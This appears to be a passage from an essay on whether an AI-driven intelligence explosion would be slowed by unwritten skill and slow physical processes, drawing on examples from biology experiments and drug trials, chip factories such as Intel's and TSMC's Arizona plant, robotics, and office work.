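Patel has a more basic doubt about an explosion that starts in a data centre. He finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn from experience, a problem people have worked on for the better part of a century.

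But researchers can often build systems that do things the researchers cannot do themselves. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in a few days, which its creators could not have done. Models in 2026 also proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, although the models had needed far more text than any mathematician to learn the subject. An AI that learns inefficiently might still discover a better way to learn, if it could try enough ideas and recognise the ones that worked.

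A Forethought reader raised a harder version of the objection in a comment on Davidson's essay. As AI research moves on, researchers have to keep acquiring a feel for new methods. There will be few examples of each one, so only an efficient learner could keep its research taste up to date. The reader thought there was a good chance that AI progress could not accelerate on a fixed stock of chips until AI learned about as efficiently as people do.

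Davidson answers in a footnote that AI could match human researchers overall while remaining worse at the parts of research with little data. It would make up for this with many copies, speed, constant checking and very long thinking, and people would keep doing those parts while they were still better at them. Later, he expects AI to learn new methods faster than people can, because thousands of copies could practise a method on the day it was discovered, when no human would have experience with it either.

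Evidence from 2026 supports part of this answer. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its normal rate. If they are roughly right, inefficient learners can already accelerate research. On the small tasks in TasteVal, the best model needed less chip time than human experts to reach a given result. But those tasks used well-documented methods, and people were still directing the research at Anthropic. Neither result shows how well models would judge ideas built on a method that was only weeks old.

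A company could test that now by giving a model a few papers about a technique invented after the model's training cutoff, and some time to experiment. It could then compare how well the model chooses experiments with how well it does so in a familiar area. A large drop would support the reader's objection and suggest that the paradigm tax is high. If a day of practice removed most of the drop, Davidson's expectation of a moderate slowdown would look more reasonable.

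If efficient learning has to come first, an explosion would start later than Davidson's account implies, but AI would be better prepared for other work by then. The same ability that let an AI keep up with new research methods should help it learn a job from a few weeks of watching and trying. AI might then be superhuman at research and poor at everything else for only a short period. If brute force is enough to start the explosion, that period could be much longer, and governments would have more time between the first signs inside AI companies and the effects on everyone else's work.

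## Biology and medicine: experiments that take months or years

Even an AI that learned quickly from experience would have to wait for biology experiments to finish, and these are often slow. A tumour takes weeks to grow in a mouse, and it may take a year to learn whether a drug for a slow disease helps. Biologists also leave many details out of their papers, and unlike mathematicians, they can seldom work out what is missing by reasoning.

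### What the cancer papers left out

From 2013 to 2020, researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from influential cancer papers published from 2010 to 2012. They chose 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest.

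The team could not plan a repeat of any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone. About half needed only a few or some clarifications from the original authors, but a fifth needed what the team called strong or extreme ones. In one of the worst cases, the paper omitted how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse, how they had injected them, and how long they had waited between injecting the substance that makes the tumour glow and measuring the light.

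The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent they gave no help or never replied. One, when asked for details, answered that "a standard procedure was used". Getting materials was also a problem. One group agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team remade the DNA itself.

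Most of these omissions are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, like the position of the capacitor in the TEA laser. An AI company could get a lot of this knowledge by paying laboratories for their notebooks and protocols.

However, full instructions were not enough. When the laboratory work began, the team had detailed protocols that outside experts had reviewed, and often the original materials. Yet 51 of the 76 experiments it started needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51. In one experiment, the mice developed the disease, but their tumours did not glow enough to measure. The team solved this by selecting brighter cells and running a pilot study to find the right timing. In another, the team could not get a gene to work in enough of the cells, even with fresh materials and advice from the original researchers, and eventually gave up.

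Some of these failures may have occurred because the researchers lacked a skill that nobody could put into words. Others may mean that the original result was wrong or depended on a condition nobody had noticed. Errington and colleagues could not always tell which explanation was right. An AI in their position would have the same difficulty and would also have to run more experiments to find out.

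The average replication took 197 weeks, or almost four years. Preparing and running the experiments took 102 of those weeks, while planning, peer review, analysis and writing took the other 95. If AI did everything outside the laboratory instantly, a replication would still take about two years. Part of the laboratory time probably went on failed attempts that a more skilled team could have avoided, since a wrong guess about an injection can mean repeating the experiment with another batch of mice.

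### Thirty-six thousand experiments in six rounds

Robots can take over some of the handwork. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and automated laboratories as a way to remove it. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins with machinery extracted from cells, which avoids keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 chose the recipes, the robots mixed and tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch.

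According to R&D World, the system tested 36,000 recipes over six months with little human involvement. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the best recipe produced 27 per cent more protein per litre than the previous best method, at a 40 per cent lower cost per gram. The new cost was $422 a gram, which implies that the old one was about $700.

*GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%* reports that the 36,000 tests were run in only six rounds. GPT-5 could therefore learn from its results about once a month on average, after each batch of some 6,000 recipes. These reactions take hours, so most of the month presumably went on preparation and scheduling, and a better-organised laboratory could run many more rounds in the same time.

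The task also suited robots because the standard test protein glows green, so an instrument could read the yield directly from the light. A laboratory testing whether a protein shrinks tumours would have no such quick measurement. It would have to wait for the tumours to grow, and better scheduling would not shorten that wait.

### Designing proteins in two days and testing them for weeks

Many drugs work by sticking to a particular protein. Designing a small protein that does this, called a binder, has historically taken months for each target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic gave two of its models internet access, existing protein-design software and, in one version of the test, up to 12,500 hours of chip time within a 48-hour session. The models chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran the software and selected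 the designs to test. They produced at least one working binder for 14 of 15 targets. Overall, 22 to 35 per cent of their designs bound, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent.

Adaptyv, the company that tested the designs, has an automated laboratory but still needs weeks to test them. Suppose design used to take three months and testing takes three weeks. Cutting design to two days would make the whole cycle almost five times as fast. Cutting it further, to two seconds, would save only another two days.

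In November 2026 OpenAI reported a test in which a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, did more of the design itself. It worked out the shapes of binders for five targets by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound, or about 11 per cent. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another.

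The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 per cent (凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构*, 2026), though success rates depend heavily on the choice of targets. In a second, easier experiment, GPT-6 kept the overall structure of small antibodies and redesigned only the loops that bind the target, and 128 of 182 designs bound.

These results show that models have learned, without a laboratory apprenticeship, much of what protein designers know. The models could draw on decades of published protein structures, which biologists had worked out one by one. To become a drug, though, a binder must also avoid binding to other proteins, stay intact in the body, have the intended effect and be safe, and each of these takes slower tests to establish.

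### An enzyme with no known function

Noticing something new in existing data can be very fast. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents found 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One family, found in viruses that infect bacteria, had long stretches of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene. This arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

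No conventional search program had been set up to look for that pattern. Claude noticed it by reading the DNA, as an experienced biologist might, which is a modest sign of research taste. But in late October Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the enzyme's function as unknown. Finding that function requires experiments, and people do all the laboratory work at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two of Mechanize's founders, argue that physical tasks like these make research jobs in general harder to automate.

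The credit is in dispute. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his team in Copenhagen had already found the same pattern and that he had regularly discussed his work with Claude. Anthropic denies having learned from those conversations. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) also reports a more basic objection, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does. This fits the history of CRISPR. Researchers in Japan described its repeats in 1987, and the experiment that showed how they protect bacteria from viruses came in 2007. But hardly anyone worked on the repeats for much of that time, so the experiments themselves needed far less than twenty years.

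### One drug, from target to trial

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs until patients can't get enough air. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, the company reported that going from finding the target to selecting the molecule took roughly 18 months. It announced the selection in early 2021.

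Testing the drug in people has taken much longer. In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but with fewer than 20 patients in each group, chance could explain a good part of the difference.

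Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the Phase III trial in July, and the first patient took the drug in September, more than five years after the company chose the molecule. In the trial, 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the researchers will compare how much lung capacity each group loses (金融界, *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药*, 2026).

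The trial could not have ended before September 2027 even if all 320 patients had enrolled on the first day. Hospitals usually need many months to find patients, so a result in 2028 is more likely. Griffin (2026), a physician, wrote in November that patients' breathing and safety remained the decisive tests.

AI shortened the time it took to choose a target and design the molecule. The disease determines most of the remaining time. Lungs scar slowly and at different rates in different people, so the trial has to follow each patient for a year. It can also enrol only people who have the disease and agree to take part. An AI with perfect knowledge of chemistry would still face these limits.

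Regulators and companies have some influence over the schedule. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported in 2025 that Insilico would skip Phase IIb in China, a middle stage that often takes a year or more. Skipping it may have saved about as much time as eliminating the original 18 months of design would. It also means the company is running its largest trial with less evidence that the drug works.

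Faster design also produces more candidates that need testing. Speakers at a forum in Shanghai in September 2026 warned that laboratories and clinical researchers were coming under pressure as the number of molecules grew, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点* (2026). They added that efficiency in the early stages does not necessarily make more drugs succeed. More than 90 per cent of drugs that reach clinical trials fail.

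### Amodei's century in a decade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes such delays seriously and still expects very fast progress. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines millions of AIs more capable than Nobel prizewinners, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what would hold them back. He lists five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at a pace of their own
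- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists are short of measurements rather than ideas
- systems so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent observer can't predict them
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects most of these obstacles to weaken with time. They might slow the AIs badly at first, but the AIs would then find ways around them, for example by developing tests in a dish that can replace tests in live animals. He therefore predicts that AI could compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

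He bases the estimate partly on how unevenly biology advances. A few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive much of the progress, and he thinks many of them could have come earlier. CRISPR is one of his examples, because biologists knew about the repeats for some 25 years before anyone used them to edit genes. More researchers with better ideas could greatly shorten such gaps. Claude's 21-hour search is an early example of the noticing step, but it doesn't yet show how fast the other steps can go.

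Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since set up a biology research group with its own laboratory, and its September 2026 announcement linked to the essay when explaining why. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, observed that most recent discoveries made with AI had come in areas where checking is relatively fast, which suggests that the first limit on Amodei's list was still a strong one.

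### Kelly's objection

In *Thinkism* (2008), the writer Kevin Kelly argued against Ray Kurzweil and others who expected superhuman AI to solve problems such as ageing almost as soon as it arrived. Kelly used the title for the belief that enough intelligence can solve such problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody, however clever, could work out how the body ages by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run many experiments, and these can go no faster than the cells' metabolism allows.

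Amodei agrees with much of this. He also rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, and he imagines AIs that design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out. The disagreement is about how many slow experiments must be done one after another.

At rentosertib's pace, a drug takes at least eight or nine years to go from the choice of a target to the result of its final trial. If each treatment had to build on what doctors learned from the last, only one could be finished in a decade. But treatments for different diseases can be tested at the same time, so a hundred could go through trials in the same nine years. Amodei's tenfold compression is therefore possible without faster trials if most of the coming century's advances are largely independent, but trials would have to become much shorter if the advances mostly build on one another.

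The measles and polio vaccines did not depend on each other's trials, but cancer doctors built up combinations of drugs over decades, with each trial testing an addition to the previous best treatment. Nobody has a good estimate of how much progress comes from independent trials and how much from trials that build on earlier ones, so Amodei's figure is an informed guess.

Kelly's argument is much weaker against an explosion in AI research, where many experiments finish within hours. An AI company could go through many rounds of improvement while rentosertib's patients completed their year of treatment. The wait would slow medical research as well as the spread of its products, but AIs would be far more capable by the time the trial's results arrived.

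### Could AI do with fewer slow steps?

Better judgement saves the most time when it prevents a failed trial. Suppose it takes six years to get from a selected molecule to a final result, one drug in ten succeeds, and a company tests its candidates one after another. The company would need 60 years on average to find a drug that works. If AI raised the success rate to three in ten, the average would fall to 20 years, even if each trial took just as long.

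It is too early to tell whether AI can improve the odds that much, since rentosertib, one of the most advanced cases, has only just entered its final trial. The protein designs are weak evidence that it can. A laboratory tests hundreds of designs at the same time, so a higher success rate mostly saves money. Also, a model that is good at predicting which proteins will stick together may be much worse at predicting whether blocking one of them will help a patient, and many drugs fail because it does not.

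The company could also test ten candidates at once. If each had a one in ten chance of success, the company would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one working drug within six years, rising to 97 per cent if each had a three in ten chance. This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will probably all fail.

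Running trials in parallel also requires more patients, whom AI can't produce. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would require 32,000 people with a rare disease willing to risk taking a placebo for a year. More effective drugs would help, as Amodei argues, because doctors can see a large benefit in a small trial. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that worked twice as well as rentosertib's makers were planning for could give an equally clear result with about 80 patients instead of 320.

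But small trials often miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in a thousand, a trial in which 320 people take it has a 73 per cent chance of including no such injury, and one in which 80 people take it has a 92 per cent chance. Regulators could approve the drug earlier and watch for injuries afterwards, as they already do in some cases, but the first people to take it would face a higher risk. Society has to decide how much risk to accept, and more intelligence would not settle that question.

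Simulation could in principle remove some slow steps altogether, and in protein design it already has. Computers now discard most of the bad candidates that biologists would once have had to make and test. Yet about 89 per cent of OpenAI's binders failed even after specialised software had screened them, and predicting how two proteins fit together is far simpler than predicting how a whole body responds to a drug over a year. Kelly accepted that simulations would get faster, but objected that researchers still have to check each one against the real process, which does not get any faster.

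But that check doesn't have to be repeated for every drug. Suppose researchers found a substance in the blood whose level after four weeks reliably predicted how much lung capacity a patient would lose in a year. Once they had confirmed this in a few full-length trials, later trials of similar drugs could take weeks. Regulators already rely on such substitutes for some diseases, such as HIV, where they approve drugs largely on the amount of virus in the blood without waiting to see who falls ill.

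Substitute measures are sometimes misleading. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would save lives, until a large trial found that patients on the drugs were more likely to die. An AI could probably propose a substitute for lung capacity in an afternoon. It could also test that substitute on patient records from earlier trials, if the companies that own the records would share them. It would need to start a new trial and wait out the year only if the earlier trials hadn't measured the right thing.

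## Chip factories and robots: skill held in hands and machines

AI research needs chips to run experiments. If automated researchers ran short of computing power, progress would have to wait for more or better chips. Chip factories' reliance on unwritten skill could then slow an intelligence explosion itself, as well as the spread of its products.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs chips that each do more calculation. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The two chip loops are slower, because a factory takes months to make a new chip and a new factory takes years to build. If a software explosion ran out of computing power, it could continue through the chip loops, but only at their pace.

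Advanced chips are already scarce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. In April 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it was adding capacity for its 3-nanometre process (the name refers to a generation of manufacturing methods, not the size of any part) to meet demand from AI customers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned capacity. Its 3-nanometre factory in Arizona should reach volume production in the second half of 2027, and the one in Japan in 2028.

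### Learning from faulty chips

A factory builds up circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, using a process similar to developing photographs. It then tests the chips and discards the faulty ones. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and much of the skill in chipmaking goes into raising it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that as much as 90 per cent of early output can be faulty, and this can fall below 10 per cent with experience. A drop from 90 to 10 per cent gives nine times as many working chips per wafer.

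Irwin and Klenow measured this learning with quarterly figures on seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled, its costs fell by about 20 per cent. A firm learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one. But a firm with a tenth of world production has rivals that together make nine times as many chips, so by this estimate it would get about three quarters of its experience from them. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

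The knowledge hardly carried over to the next product. In five of the seven generations, experience with earlier chips had no significant effect on costs, and in the other two the effect was only marginally significant. A newer paper, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), found a similar learning rate, about 22 per cent, but also substantial learning from one technology to another within a manufacturer. It used about 17,000 survey responses from companies that bought chips from contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. It excluded memory chips, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also had to infer costs from prices, and knew only the country where each order was made.

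Goldberg and colleagues also found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without a lot of foreign technology, which arrived through investment, licences, joint research and hired engineers. Nuclear weapons spread more easily, since France and China apparently built theirs without experienced designers. But a chip maker has to match the yields of competitors who keep improving, while a bomb only has to work. Foreign technology also includes machines, so the history doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from missing skill.

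A better learner might need fewer wafers to reach a good yield. Irwin and Klenow note that learning may depend on active monitoring by managers as well as on production, and a modern factory records far more measurements than its engineers can study. However, an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. If a fault shows up only in the finished chip, and each attempt to fix it depends on the last, engineers get about four attempts a year. They catch many faults sooner by measuring the wafer after individual steps. AI would also have little to gain on a mature production line, because once 90 per cent of the chips work, fixing every remaining fault would raise output by only 11 per cent.

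### Copying a factory down to the paint

Engineers may have to relearn much of a chipmaking process when it moves to another factory. Intel used to let each factory adapt a process to its own equipment, so each one in effect had to repeat the same learning. For one generation of chips, a new factory took about a year to match the yields of the development line. In one case, a difference as trivial as the length of a cooling hose ruined the results, much as a slightly long electrical lead could stop a TEA laser from working.

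In the 1990s Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme STVP, an Intel executive recalls telling a meeting of 21 people that they could vote on the policy, but that he had 22 votes. Every factory got the same equipment and recipes, and even the same paint and floor tiles. Engineers had to match the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, the manager of an Arizona plant says his staff spent weeks reproducing the air of the Oregon factory, because a difference in humidity alone could change the yield substantially.

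The policy let Intel transfer knowledge that nobody had put into words, because engineers no longer needed to know which details mattered. It also made faults easier to trace. When a subtle defect appeared in the metal wiring of some chips, the engineers had only a few differences between the factories to check, and within a week they found a typing error in a recipe. Eventually, new Intel factories matched the original factory's yields from their first wafers.

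An AI that ran chip factories could also use Copy Exactly without understanding every step. But the method works only for a process that somebody has already perfected, and Intel did not use it while developing new processes. It therefore helps the chip-production loop much more than the chip-technology loop.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and broke ground in 2021. It planned to reach full production in 2024 but postponed this to 2025 because of labour problems, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). TSMC said that too few local workers knew how to install equipment in a chip factory, a claim the construction unions disputed. The company brought in experienced staff and sent American recruits to train in Taiwan. In 2024 the magazine Rest of World reported that about half of the roughly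 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

TSMC's Arizona factory made its first engineering wafers in April 2024. By October, according to the head of TSMC's American business, its yield was 4 per cent better than at comparable plants in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). Volume production began late that year. TSMC's engineers in Taiwan had already mastered the process, so Arizona is a case of transferred skill rather than new learning.

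The Arizona fab's exact yield is uncertain, and the evidence comes mostly from TSMC executives, who have an interest in reassuring customers. In January 2026 Wei claimed only that Arizona's main measures were approaching Taiwan's, according to Wang and Kuo's *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) puts the yield at around 92 per cent in May, a few points above Taiwan's, but gives no source. It's safer to conclude that the two yields are close.

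Transferring skill took up little of TSMC's schedule. About three years passed between breaking ground and the first engineering wafers, but only about eight months between those wafers and volume production. Some of the training happened during construction, so eight months understates the effort. But even if a perfectly trained workforce had made the last stage instantaneous, TSMC would still have needed about three years.

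The second factory is following a similar course. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Before then, the company has to install the equipment and get it working reliably, and customers have to check that their designs work on the new line. Chen (2026) reported in July that the equipment would start to arrive in the last quarter of 2026 (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date.

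A shortage of experienced people may still limit how many factories TSMC can open at once. In September one of its chief operating officers, Y.J. Mii, described a gap in talent management abroad (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). Putting copies of one expert AI model in every factory could relieve some of the shortage, but people or robots would still have to install the equipment.

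### A faster design still needs a factory

Engineers design chips on computers and simulate most of their behaviour before making a sample, so AI can practise this work much as it practises programming. Google DeepMind says its AlphaChip system has helped arrange the components of Google's AI chips since 2020, though some outside researchers dispute that it beats older tools.

An advanced chip typically takes about two years to design, and a factory then needs three months or more to make the first samples. If AI cut the design time to one month, a new chip could be ready for testing after four months instead of 27. Each serious mistake that the simulations missed would add about three more months. But existing production lines could make the new chip, so the chip-technology loop doesn't always have to wait for a new factory.

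Developing a new chip manufacturing process usually takes several years of experiments on real wafers, often with new machines. Process engineers therefore have to wait for results, as biologists do, as well as learn what other engineers haven't written down.

Existing factories could also switch to AI chips. According to GeekRadar, Apple says TSMC's first Arizona plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. In an emergency, or for enough money, TSMC could use much of that capacity for AI instead. This would avoid years of construction, but companies could do it only once. An AI processor also needs fast memory, which a packaging plant has to connect to it. TSMC only began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.

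### What robots could do in late 2026

Machines already carry wafers around a modern chip factory. People are needed mainly to construct the building, install and repair equipment, and diagnose problems. Producing chips without human labour would require robots that could do all of these jobs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with a 96 per cent success rate. The robot was working in a real factory, but on a narrow task. We can't tell from the success rate alone how fast the robot was, how much practice it had had with those parts, or how it would cope with an unfamiliar fault. Errors also accumulate over longer jobs. If a repair had 50 steps and the robot completed each one 96 per cent of the time, it would finish without a mistake only 13 per cent of the time,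 unless it could notice and correct its errors.

Language models made for general use can control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had several models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This result modestly supports Davidson's view that general learning ability can carry over to unfamiliar work. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work difficult, such as worn parts, slippery surfaces and cables that bend unpredictably. Since the model often failed even without these difficulties, it is a long way from being able to install a machine that prints chips.

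### People directed by AI

The lack of capable robots might matter less if AI could tell people what to do. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production could enter a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first, because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect and a company can't copy a robot as it copies a model. They expect AI to direct human workers before robots take over the physical work.

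Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, and that better organisation could make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

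The sapphire measurement suggests that instructions would achieve less than this at first, since the Glasgow physicists still failed after a week with an expert at their side. An AI speaking through an earpiece could tell a new technician where a component goes, but she would still have to learn by practice how tightly to fasten it. Former office workers would have the most to learn. A tenfold gain is also implausible inside an existing chip factory, where output depends mainly on machines that already run day and night. AI direction would probably help more with construction and installation, for which TSMC said it lacked skilled people in Arizona.

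The cameras would also record how skilled people work, which is the data that robots lack. So even if AI direction only doubled output, it could shorten the wait for robots that can do the work themselves. Video would miss some things, such as how hard a technician is pressing, but gloves with pressure sensors could record part of what it misses.

### How quickly could factories double?

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how long a fully automated industry would take to double its number of robots. The first is based on American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If all of that output went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect good management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

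The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, and as well as a very productive person, might do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But making more robots would also require new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at a doubling time of about a year. They put less weight on this estimate. Their main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but an appendix gives a few years. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

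They expect each doubling in the number of robots to be faster than the last, because factories get better at making robots as they make more. From cost data for many industries, they estimate that the cost of making a robot would halve after one to five doublings, which would double the growth rate. Irwin and Klenow's figure fits this range, since costs that fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience halve after about three doublings.

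Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of a product hardly helps with the next. If that holds for robots and chips, a factory that keeps changing them has to keep relearning. This is a weaker objection to the long-run cost data, which cover industries whose products changed many times and still got cheaper. But each change would still bring some months of poor yields, and those months would matter more as doubling times got shorter.

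Build times are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Without any other limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. But if nobody can build and equip a factory in less than six months, every doubling from the fifth onwards takes six months, and growth settles at fourfold a year. Ord expects any faster-than-exponential growth to end this way, when a round of the feedback loop can't get any shorter. Fourfold growth would still be extraordinary for heavy industry. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, however, the first four would take almost nine years.

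Six months is optimistic for a chip factory today. Davidson and Hadshar point out that builders have completed very ambitious factories in under a year, such as Tesla's car plant in Shanghai. But TSMC took about three and a half years to get from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production, although it already had a working process to copy. In the earlier example of a software explosion without extra burdens, ten doublings of efficiency took 26 months. An AI company might therefore make a thousandfold gain in software before a factory begun on the same day produced its first chip. If a lack of computing power stalled software progress after the first few doublings, the factory would still be under construction.

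The slowest part of the chain is also not visible in averages for all manufacturing. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could slow if one essential kind of equipment improved more slowly than the rest and had no substitute. In chipmaking, an obvious candidate is the machines that print the finest circuits. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them, and it relies on specialist suppliers for parts such as near-perfect mirrors. These firms would have to double their output before the number of chip factories could double. Their experienced staff would have to train newcomers, or AI systems, while still filling existing orders.

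## Office work: knowledge held inside firms

Most office workers already work on computers, so an AI could start on their jobs without a robot body. It also wouldn't have to wait for physical processes such as tumour growth or wafer production. But it would usually lack knowledge of the particular firm, such as which customer always pays late, whose approval a discount really needs, and why the sales team ignores half the fields in its database. New employees learn this from colleagues over months, and few firms have written it down.

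In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor count knowledge held inside firms among the reasons they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually.

### Speed limits from the laboratory to the office

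Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if invention speeds up, it still takes time for companies to turn new methods into products, for people to start using them, and for firms and governments to reorganise around them.

Developing a product takes a long time when mistakes are harmful and the task is hard to simulate. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, since a better car could drive in more places and collect better data. But each expansion had to be safe, and the process took more than two decades.

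Tests can also mislead developers who don't know the workplace. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A nurse on the ward could probably have told the developers about this problem.

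Then people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Reorganising the firm takes longest. Factory owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric one gained little. The large gains came some 40 years after the first power station, when owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

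Unwritten knowledge adds to the delay because an AI can't acquire it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will have to learn it through trial and correction in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. Firms may also be unwilling to share sensitive data with an AI company, and the law may forbid it in fields such as healthcare.

They say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because these limits lie outside the AI. They repeat the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, although they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory without suddenly putting everyone out of work. He listed tacit knowledge in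 medicine and law among the barriers that would take decades to overcome.

The argument is strong for regulation and reorganisation but weaker for tacit knowledge. Better learning methods could reduce the number of rounds of trial and correction an AI needs. Copies of an AI could also learn in many firms at once. If an AI needed three months to learn how one firm works, its copies could learn how 10,000 firms work in the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently in every setting.

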